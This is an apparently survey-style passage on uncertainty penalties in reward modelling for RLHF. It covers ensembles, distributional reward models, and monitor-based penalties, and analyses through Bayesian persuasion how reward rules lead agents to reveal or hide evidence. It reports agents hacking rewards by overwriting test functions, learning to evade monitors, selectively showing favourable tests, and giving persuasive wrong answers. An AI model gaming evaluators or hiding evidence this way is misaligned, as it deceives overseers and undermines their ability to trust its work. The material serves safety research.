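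Other risk-averse methods address variation among a model's answers, rather than the uncertainty an evaluator may have about any single answer. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on the average of its worst responses to each prompt, which is CVaR applied to the model's own output. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes a way to control the full distribution of harm a policy causes by comparing it with a reference policy's distribution.

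An agent can't respond to the evaluator's uncertainty if its reward is already an average of the possible scores. If an agent only writes rewrites and each earns its expected score of 6.6, the worst half of its responses also averages 6.6, and CVaR shows no risk. If training instead uses sampled scores of 9 or 1, the worst half averages 4.2, and CVaR favours the plain answer. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about noisy human judgements, and recommends learning the whole distribution of total reward before applying a risk measure.

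### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Most human feedback consists of choices between two answers, with no probabilities attached. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced a way to get a distribution of scores from such data. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing.

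In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. A reply that mentions the grant is worth 5 to high-income users and 10 to the rest, while a reply without it is worth 6 and 0. The first reply is better on average, at 6 against 4.8, but 80% of users prefer the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model, given enough data, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. With this reward, the chatbot would learn to leave the grant out. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

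Distributional preference learning trains a model to output a distribution of values for each answer. One version uses a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In the normal version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is

*Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))*,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model adjusts its means and standard deviations until these chances fit people's choices.

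Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured how much of the variation in value the answers explained. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share revealed the mixture, even though the model had no information about which goal each rater had followed. They also tried ranking answers by the 1% quantile. On prompts designed to elicit harm, this cut the rate of preferring a harmful reply to a safe one from 32% to 13% in the version with fixed scores.

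Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula's predictions stay the same if every mean rises by the same amount, or if all means and standard deviations double. Comparisons therefore can't determine the scale. The scale doesn't affect the ranking when the reward is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, because both parts double together, but it can when the reward has a variance penalty. At β = 20, the rewrite's reward is about 6.3, above the plain answer's 6. If all means and standard deviations double but β stays at 20, the rewrite's reward is 11.9, below the plain answer's 12.

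Fang and colleagues add two rough labels that record whether an answer scores above a low mark and whether it scores above a high one. If an answer has an 84% chance of scoring above 3 and a 50% chance of scoring above 7, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the quality of the scale depends on the quality of those models.

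The method also assumes that the distribution of scores has a single peak. The rewrite is worth either 9 or 1, so it exceeds 3 and 7 with the same probability, which is impossible under a normal distribution. Dorka avoids this assumption by predicting 19 quantiles. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sampled score. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have several peaks.

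### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their spread does not represent doubt caused by limited data, and that it can remain however much data the model receives. The spread of an ensemble, by contrast, tends to shrink once its members have enough data, even if the people who supplied the data never agree. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the standard reward model assumes one fixed reward function behind everyone's choices and attributes all inconsistency to random error in choosing. Under that assumption, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is ignorance. A penalty on "uncertainty" can therefore mean different things, depending on the model used to estimate it.

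Pessimism is best justified when the spread reflects ignorance, because an agent that searches for high scores tends to find answers that the evaluator scores unreliably. For this reason, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty, to keep the agent to answers that the reward model can score with confidence. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar an answer is by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The penalty depends on the network's error, which is larger on unusual answers. But an excellent rewrite may be as unfamiliar as a trick, and would then lose as much reward.

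When the spread comes from inconsistent marking, the principal can average more marks. If 100 marks for the rewrite have a standard deviation of 3.7 and their errors are independent, the standard error of their mean is 0.37. Subtracting that from the mean gives 6.2, and the rewrite wins. If the principal subtracts the full standard deviation instead, the result is 2.9 however many marks it collects. This larger penalty steers the agent towards answers that are easy to mark consistently, whether or not they are better.

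Real disagreement remains even when every mark is careful, and using a low quantile then determines whose opinion counts. In the Pell Grant example, the 1% quantile is 5 for the reply that mentions the grant and 0 for the other, so using it protects the minority. But suppose a frank reply is worth 9 to 98% of users and 3 to the rest. Its 1% quantile is 3, so it loses to a bland reply that everyone values at 4. Dorka wants to penalise answers that some users find excellent and others poor, since even occasional bad responses can put users off. This may suit a public chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. A chatbot that can ask users what they want has less need to avoid answers that divide them.

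Wang and colleagues measured how often ratings differ in a dataset where several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. Wang and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement, but each person rated an answer only once, so careless marking can't be ruled out. Having the same people rate the answers again would help to distinguish the two. The researchers' model predicted a distribution of scores with several peaks for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

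Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures ignorance by the disagreement within an ensemble, measures the variance among annotators separately, and lowers the reward for both. This assumes that the reward can be further from the true value when either measure is higher. But the error could be in either direction, so an uncertain answer may already be underrated. And where annotators truly disagree, their average rating may accurately measure what the answer is worth to people overall. Lowering the reward would then only discourage answers on which people differ.

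## Do uncertainty penalties reduce reward hacking in experiments?

An uncertainty penalty can stop an agent from gaming its reward only if the evaluator is unsure about the answers that game it. Such an answer might look odd enough to make the evaluator unsure, or the evaluator might be confident that it is excellent. Theory doesn't show which is more common, so researchers have run experiments with and without the penalties.

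### The gold-judge test

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to score the agent's answers separately from the reward it is trained on, and people are too slow and expensive to score every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true value. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

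The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of their procedures was best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the gold score followed a simple curve,

*gold score = d(α − βd)*,

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β how quickly its errors catch up. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by *d* = α/β the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies gave later and higher peaks.

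Coste and colleagues used the same design in 2023 to test ensembles of five proxies, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In best-of-N selection, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing variance each almost eliminated the late fall in gold score and improved that score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering the gold score. The benefits remained when the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the gold model's choices.

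This test suits ensembles unusually well. The gold model both supplies the training choices and defines true value, so the choices contain no systematic mistakes. A proxy's errors come from its small size, too few training examples or random noise in the choices, and separately trained proxies tend to make different errors. Human raters, however, make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long answers, and every proxy trained on their choices can learn the same mistakes.

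*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, tested ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences. Ensembles beat single reward models, especially when their members differed from the earliest stage of training. But the agents could still game the ensembles, because the members made similar errors. In one task, the agents drifted towards answers formatted as lists, which all the members overrated.

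A larger ensemble doesn't fix shared errors. Suppose every member has a tenth of all exploitable flaws, because these come from the raters, and each member has any other flaw with an independent probability of 0.3. Under the lowest-score rule, exploiting a flaw earns reward only if every member has it. That is true of 10.2% of flaws with five members and 10.0% with twenty. The agent then learns to exploit these flaws.

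Hahami and colleagues, who derived the ensemble rules from a single formula, ran no experiments. They illustrate the formula with an example in which eight of ten reward models give a suspect answer a high score and two give it a low one. Pessimism helps in this example because at least one model scores the answer low.

### Choosing the more familiar answer

Yu and colleagues, whose penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, tested it on problems with known solutions, so they didn't need a gold model. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model picked one. In this test, hacking meant that accuracy fell as the reward model chose from more answers. Each pair of figures in the table gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

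| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and also raised the best accuracy. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% gain, but this is the relative increase from the reward model's final accuracy to the best accuracy with the penalty. With 512 answers in both cases, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model's scores reduced accuracy there, and the penalty helped by outweighing them.

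One example suggests that the penalty may respond to an answer's format rather than its correctness. In a math problem, Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, is 100 pounds. One long answer gave 50 and left out the required final line. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably made the answer look unfamiliar. A wrong answer with the right final line might have stayed first.

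In one comparison, halving the error of the network that reproduces the reward model's features lowered the accuracy with 512 answers from 82.2% to 80.2%, apparently because the better network could also reproduce the features of unusual answers. When the network had to reproduce the output of a random network instead, accuracy at the same penalty weight fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. The penalty therefore relies on distinctions that the reward model already makes internally, and it is likely to miss flaws that don't affect the model's features.

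Best-of-N selection is also an easier test than training. The language model never learns from the penalised score, so it can't adapt to it. Selection only picks from answers the model would have given anyway.

### Avoiding traps without reaching the goal

Singha trained agents on rewards discounted for uncertainty, but in small simulated worlds. The agent moves around a grid. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, 4 for each visit to a trap square and −0.1 for any other step. The principal doesn't want the agent on the traps, so visiting them counts as hacking. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators.

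On the largest grid, an ordinary agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the uncertainty-aware agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three established methods that restrain the agent in other ways did no better than the ordinary agent.

The uncertainty-aware agent seems to have avoided most of the traps without completing the task. Its average reward per episode was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the ordinary agent, which Singha explains as the intended result of avoiding the traps. But both rewards are also what the agents would earn if every episode lasted 100 steps and neither agent reached the goal. The ordinary agent's 42.895 trap visits and 57.105 other steps per episode would then total 165.87, and the uncertainty-aware agent's 2.74 visits and 97.26 other steps would total 1.23. The same calculation gives the reported rewards of the other three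 methods. So it appears that no agent in this comparison ever reached the goal, although the calculation assumes 100 steps and the stated limit for this grid is 80.

The smallest grid shows a similar result. The true return rose from −19.8 for the ordinary agent to −4.0 for the uncertainty-aware one. However, an agent that wandered until the 40-step limit would also get −4.0, because each step carries a penalty of 0.1. If trap visits were the only measure, an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

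The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to detect. One annotator's marks were designed to have a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was higher on the traps. On the smallest grid, the ensemble alone cut trap visits from about 16 per episode to 4, the annotators alone cut them to 9, and the two together cut them to about zero. The result for the ensemble alone is better evidence that uncertainty can flag hacks, because the ensemble's uncertainty was not designed to be higher on the traps.

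### Reward models that leave things out

An uncertainty penalty works better when hacks stand out from ordinary answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to make hacks stand out with InfoRM, a reward model that condenses each answer into a short internal summary. The model is trained to keep only the information that helps predict which answer people prefer. The method then subtracts a penalty from the reward, which grows with the distance between an answer's summary and those of answers written before reward training. They prove that this penalty is a form of pessimism.

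The InfoRM experiments trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the results with those of other training methods. There was no gold score, so GPT-4 also labelled the hacks, looking for excessive caution, replies that missed the point, and wordy or repetitive text. The hacks it found lay far from ordinary replies in InfoRM's compressed internal summaries. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal features were a much less reliable sign of hacking.

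InfoRM with the penalty beat all three kinds of ensemble that Coste and colleagues tested. The table gives the percentage of comparisons InfoRM won minus the percentage it lost on requests for help, so a smaller number means the ensemble did better.

| Language model | Average of ensemble | Lowest score | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 37.3 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 17.3 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
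| Mistral-7B | 31.3 | 47.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 33.9 | 32.1 |

The lowest-score rule was clearly the best of the three for Llama2, but for Mistral and Qwen the plain average was best and the lowest-score rule was worst. Results on harmlessness prompts followed a similar pattern. The comparison is indirect, since each ensemble was compared with InfoRM and not with the other ensembles, but it gives little support to the idea that a more pessimistic ensemble is generally safer or more useful.

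Filtering out irrelevant information wasn't always enough alone. On the harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without its penalty lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty, narrowly for Llama3 and by 38% to 30% for Qwen. Adding the penalty turned both losses into wins. Where there was less hacking to prevent, the penalty made little difference to helpfulness. In GPT-4's judgement, InfoRM with the penalty won 26% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24%. However, GPT-4 both chose the winners and decided what counted as a hack. If training taught the models a habit that GPT-4 overrates, it would appear as an improvement in these results.

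Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also try to remove misleading features from the reward. Their model scores an answer with a weighted sum of factors. Each factor's strength varies from answer to answer, but its weight is the same for all answers. Strengths and weights can't be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. Both are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The spread in an answer's factor strengths represents ambiguity in people's choices, and the spread in the weights represents the model's own uncertainty.

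Duan and colleagues use "hacking" to mean that an agent earns a high score through features such as length or style without serving what people want. They report that their model substantially reduces hacking and performs better on unfamiliar data. The method combines uncertainty with a preference for few factors, so an improvement over a standard reward model could come from either. The model also has no way to mark length as irrelevant. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices and can remain as a factor.

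### Rubrics and the models that check them

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for an open-ended task, and a verifier is the model that checks answers against it. An agent can earn undeserved reward through verifier error or through a gap in the rubric. Suppose a medical rubric gives credit for telling a patient with chest pain when to seek emergency care. The verifier might wrongly accept a vague remark about seeing a doctor. An answer could also meet every criterion but recommend a dangerous dose of a drug the rubric doesn't cover.

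In a May 2026 study, Scale AI trained a policy against one verifier and had a panel of three others judge the results. This design helps separate verifier error from gaps in the rubric. Suppose the training verifier gives an answer 9 points out of 10, the panel gives it 6 on the same rubric, and a doctor who reads it without the rubric gives it 4. The 3-point difference between the training verifier and the panel suggests verifier error, and the 2-point difference between the panel and the doctor suggests a gap in the rubric.

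Disagreement among verifiers can reveal verifier error, unless they all make the same mistake, but it doesn't reveal a gap in the rubric. If the rubric lacks a criterion that would rule out a dangerous answer, the verifiers may all be certain, and correct, that the answer meets every criterion listed. A reward that falls as the verifiers' uncertainty rises would then give that answer full marks. The principal would have to find the gap by judging some answers as a whole and then add the missing criterion.

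### Penalties from a monitor

The evaluator can also directly estimate how likely an answer is to be a hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used such estimates in training in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used two monitors: a large language model that read the answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations.

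Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In the main task it wrote programs, earning 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. It could also earn the points by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They counted a training run as hacked if answers that did this came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers became less than half as common as before training. They measured useful performance separately, with the loophole closed. They ran each set-up ten times.

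| Use of the monitor's score | Effect on a suspicious answer | Result in the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for scores above a threshold | loses a fixed amount of reward | most runs still hacked at the standard settings |
| Penalty in proportion to the score | loses more reward as suspicion rises | at double weight, the agent ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs |
| Screening | leaves the training data, with no reward or penalty | some runs still hacked with the probe, and the language-model monitor gained nothing |

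Small or infrequent penalties did not prevent hacking, but larger or more frequent ones generally reduced it. When the penalty dominated the reward, however, the agent learned more about the monitor than about programming. Agents trained against either kind of monitor learned to evade it. At the standard settings, they performed about as well as the untrained model and far worse than an agent trained without the loophole.

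The rewards show roughly how accurate a monitor has to be. Suppose it is right about a share *a* of all answers, whether honest or not, and that an answer it flags loses 3 points. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the average rewards are

*hack: 3.5 − 3a*

*honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.35, hacking earns a reward of 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25, the figures Wong and colleagues give. Honest work earns more than hacking whenever *a* is above 1 − *s*/2, which is 0.825 here.

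By the same calculation, easier problems might help because the monitor can be less accurate. The agent started out solving 20% of the hardest set and 49% of the easiest, so the accuracy the monitor needs falls from 90% to about 75%. Even without a monitor, hacking appeared in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the hardest, and it began about 70 steps later. The agents trained on easier problems also scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same final test.

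A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were given the right answer but reversed it at random, so they were right 70% or 90% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors are harmless, as Christiano's standard for rewards suggests, because the agent can't predict which hacks will get past the monitor. A real monitor makes the same mistake about the same kind of answer every time, so the agent can find it during training.

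Stronger judges worked better in training, even though the four language-model judges were about equally accurate beforehand. The agent solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with the most capable judge and 12.7% after training with the standard one. Giving a judge time to reason before it scored an answer helped one of two models and hurt the other.

Wong and colleagues then tried a better design in two other tasks. They lowered the threshold for suspicion, used easier problems, and either chose a stronger judge or switched the probe from penalties to screening. In the medical chat task, hacking meant agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Compared with training without a monitor, the better design reduced hacking by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge. Performance fell by about 1 point with the probe and not at all with the judge.

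In the other task, the agent wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The improved judge reduced this hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared once the agent started hacking. Developers who test a monitor only on hacks they already know about can therefore badly overestimate how many it will catch.

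### Larger agents and imperfect gold judges

The language models in the recent experiments had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models have. A larger agent can search for subtler flaws in its evaluator, though a larger evaluator may have fewer of them. Wong and colleagues varied the judge but kept the same small agent, so the benefit they found from a stronger judge may shrink with a larger agent. The loopholes they studied were also known in advance and easy to label. In ordinary training, developers have no list of hacks to help them set the threshold or the size of the penalty.

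A gold judge that shares some of the proxy's errors can make a harmful method look helpful. Suppose padding an answer lowers its true value by 1 point, but the proxy overrates padded answers by 3 points and the gold judge overrates them by 2. Training will add padding because it raises the proxy's score by 2. The gold score also rises by 1, so the experiment records an improvement although every padded answer is worse. Using problems with checkable solutions avoids this, but those are the problems where a principal least needs an uncertain evaluator.

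## What does each reward rule lead the agent to reveal or hide?

The reward depends on the evaluator's doubts, which the agent can influence. For example, a model that rewrites a program can choose how clearly to write the code, whether to include tests, and whether to mention a weak spot. Whether training encourages openness depends on how the reward changes with the evaluator's beliefs.

### The prosecutor and the judge

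In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask when one party can gain by controlling what another learns. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly.

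Without an investigation, the judge never convicts. If every investigation uncovers the truth, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Half of the 60% of defendants it points to are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

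The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and applies Bayes' rule, so, by the law of iterated expectations, the judge's average belief in guilt stays at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can't change this average but can choose how the judge's beliefs spread around it, which helps because the judge convicts once the belief in guilt reaches 50%.

### How the reward curves

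Kamenica and Gentzkow don't discuss training rewards, but their theorem applies to such rewards. Let *q* be the evaluator's probability that the rewrite in the speed-up example is sound, which starts at 0.7. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the rewrite is sound and only decides what evidence the evaluator will see. Different results will lead to different values of *q*, but those values must average 0.7. The agent's average reward is the average of *R(q)* over them.

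If *R(q)* is a straight line, the spread of beliefs makes no difference. If it is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, spreading beliefs out raises the average reward. If it is concave, spreading them out lowers it. The expected score is 1 + 8*q*, a straight line. The pessimistic exponential form that Hahami and colleagues derived is

*R(q) = −β log[q exp(−9/β) + (1 − q) exp(−1/β)]*.

The expression in brackets is linear in *q*, and the negative logarithm of a linear expression is convex. The optimistic form has a plus sign in front of the logarithm, so it is concave. The variance of the rewrite's score is 64*q*(1 − *q*), which is concave, so subtracting it gives a convex reward.

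The table shows the average reward for a rewrite when the evaluator sees no evidence, the result of one test, or conclusive evidence. Every sound rewrite passes the test, and half of the faulty ones fail it.

| Reward rule | No evidence | One test | Conclusive evidence | The agent gains by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | neither |
| Average of the worst half (CVaR) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 | revealing |
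| Pessimistic exponential form, β = 2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 | revealing |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | revealing |
| Lowest possible value | 1 | 1 | 6.6 | revealing everything |
| Optimistic exponential form, β = 2 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 | hiding |

When the evidence is conclusive, every rule gives a reward of 9 for a sound rewrite and 1 for a faulty one. The rules differ only in the reward they give when some doubt remains.

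The expected score gives the agent no reason to hide or provide evidence, so a small additional incentive can determine which it does. For example, if the reward also penalizes long answers, the agent learns to leave out its tests.

Under the pessimistic exponential form, revealing everything doubles the reward and changes which answer the agent prefers. Without evidence, the agent prefers the plain answer because it earns 6, while the rewrite earns 3.3. Conclusive evidence raises the rewrite's reward to 6.6, so the agent chooses the rewrite instead. The principal therefore loses much less from pessimism when the agent can prove that its work is good. The lowest-value rule is harsher because it gives no extra reward for partial evidence. If a conclusive test is impossible, the agent has no reason to run a weaker one.

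### Pass marks reward selective evidence

Suppose the evaluator passes any work with an expected score of at least 7, and the agent is rewarded only for passing. To pass, a rewrite must have at least a 0.75 probability of being sound. Without evidence, that probability is 0.7, so no rewrite passes. With full disclosure, 70% of rewrites pass.

The agent can do better by choosing tests that every sound rewrite passes and that catch only two in nine of the faulty ones. Of 900 rewrites, 630 are sound and 270 are faulty. The tests catch 60, and the other 840, about 93%, pass. A quarter of those 840, or 210, are faulty. The evaluator knows this and still passes the work because its expected score is exactly 7.

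If the principal uses the plain answer whenever a rewrite fails, selective testing gives an average value of 6.9, while full disclosure would give 8.1. The agent's best choice also depends on the evaluator's starting belief. If 80% of rewrites were sound, a rewrite would have an expected score of 7.4 and pass without evidence, so the agent would do best to hide everything.

The 5% quantile is a pessimistic rule, but it works like a pass mark. The reward is 9 if the evaluator is at least 95% sure that the rewrite is sound, and 1 otherwise. An agent that discloses every fault gets an average reward of 6.6. An agent that hides just enough faults to make 5% of the approved rewrites faulty gets 6.9. A pessimistic rule encourages full disclosure only if its reward is convex in the evaluator's beliefs.

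Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the agent commits in advance to what it will show. A trained model's habits act as a similar commitment if the evaluator has seen enough of its work to know what its evidence is worth. They prove that an agent without this commitment can't do better, provided the evaluator is Bayesian. So 93% is the highest pass rate the agent can achieve against a Bayesian evaluator who understands its habits.

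### When silence counts as bad news

A model that has already noticed a fault in its rewrite has private information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies a salesman in this position. The salesman knows several facts about a product and can withhold them, but he can't misstate them because the buyer can check. She buys more when she expects higher quality, which raises his commission. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, he ends up revealing everything relevant to her decision.

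Suppose rewrites are worth 9, 5 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can prove what its rewrite is worth. If the agent never provided proof, the evaluator would score every rewrite at the expected value of 5. An agent with a rewrite worth 9 would therefore do better to prove it. Rewrites without proof would then be worth 5 or 1, averaging 3, so an agent with a rewrite worth 5 would also provide proof to avoid a score of 3. Only the worst rewrites would come without proof, and the evaluator could infer that any such rewrite was worth 1. Harbaugh and To (2005) call this the standard "unraveling" result.

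Unravelling also works with the expected score. In the original example, an agent that can prove a rewrite sound earns 9 for it. An unproven rewrite earns 1, so when the rewrite is faulty, the agent gives the plain answer and earns 6. The principal gets an average of 8.1, the most it can get from honest use of the agent's knowledge. This requires the evaluator to treat a missing proof as evidence that the rewrite is faulty. The lowest-value rule has the same effect automatically, because it gives 1 to any rewrite that might be faulty.

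A reader of Christiano's posts suggested that an overseer should give low ratings to actions it doesn't understand. This works well if the agent could easily have shown why the action was good, but Christiano's objection still applies to actions that work for reasons nobody can demonstrate.

Unravelling breaks down if the evaluator can't tell whether the agent has anything to withhold. Milgrom mentions this case but doesn't analyse it. Suppose a conclusive test record exists for only half of the rewrites, and the agent shows it only when it is favourable. A rewrite submitted without a record then has a 54% chance of being sound and an expected score of 5.3. An agent whose record reveals a fault earns 5.3 by hiding the record and 1 by showing it.

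The evaluator's time is also limited. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this, so she assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. She isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from full disclosure. An evaluator who reads three results from an agent's hundred tests has the same problem.

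Providing evidence may reduce the agent's reward. If proof takes away 2.5 points in the example with three values, an agent with one of the best rewrites still provides it, since 6.5 is more than the 3 for silence. But an agent with a rewrite worth 5 would get only 2.5 with proof, so it stays silent. Adding a second agent or a better outside test doesn't always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when senders must give up some payoff to disclose, each may disclose less because others are disclosing, which can leave the receiver worse off.

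The agent can also avoid learning the unfavourable facts. Kamenica (2019) describes a version of the persuasion model in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. The outcomes match those of the original model. So under the pass mark, the agent would run the weak tests and report every result honestly, but a quarter of the passed work would still be faulty. A principal who wants the faults found has to specify the tests as well as require honest reporting.

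### When the evaluator's average belief can move

All these results assume that the evaluator starts with accurate probabilities and knows how the agent selects its evidence. If either assumption fails, the agent may be able to raise the evaluator's average belief.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) shows that when the two sides start with different beliefs, persuasion can benefit the persuader in cases where it wouldn't if their beliefs were the same. In a related result, Kartik and colleagues prove that each side expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to its own.

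In training, the agent's earnings depend on the actual share of sound rewrites. Suppose the evaluator believes that 70% are sound but only 50% are. With the expected-score reward, the agent earns 6.6 if it hides all the evidence and an average of 5 if it reveals it, so it learns to hide it. If 90% were sound, it would earn an average of 8.2 by revealing the evidence. The expected-score reward therefore encourages the agent to hide evidence when the evaluator is too trusting, which is when the principal most needs that evidence.

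The pessimistic exponential form allows more room for error. At β = 2, an unexplained rewrite gets a reward of 3.3, so the agent does better by disclosing everything as long as more than 29% of rewrites are sound. This is a reason to be mildly pessimistic even when the principal doesn't object to risk, provided the agent can't fake its evidence.

An evaluator who doesn't know how the agent selects its evidence is easier to exploit. Suppose sound rewrites pass every test and faulty ones pass each test with probability 0.5. The agent runs ten tests and shows three that passed. An evaluator who thinks the agent ran only those three raises the probability that the rewrite is sound from 0.7 to 0.95, which gives the rewrite an expected score of 8.6. But about 95% of faulty rewrites pass at least three tests out of ten, so the correct expected score is only 6.7. Across all rewrites, the agent's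 average reward rises from 6.6 to about 8.5 even though its work hasn't improved.

Requiring the results of a fixed list of tests would prevent this trick. AISI asks more generally whether limiting the form of an agent's messages could make it reveal more. It lists this as an open problem, along with how well the persuasion model holds up when the participants make errors.

Human evaluators' errors don't always cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was systematic and biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

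### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People judged the models' output from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers knew the correct results.

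| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The researchers counted an answer as approved when the person was more than 50% confident in it, so even a Bayesian evaluator might approve more answers after training without any change in average belief, just as the judge convicts more defendants. The error rates are harder to explain this way. After training with the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers to questions, up from 42.9%. A Bayesian evaluator who understood the model's habits would be wrong at most half the time on average.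 These evaluators didn't know which model had written each answer, but they hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The programming reward resembled a pass mark, which the model met by passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote themselves. Answers to questions also became more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flaw in the reward seems to be responsible.

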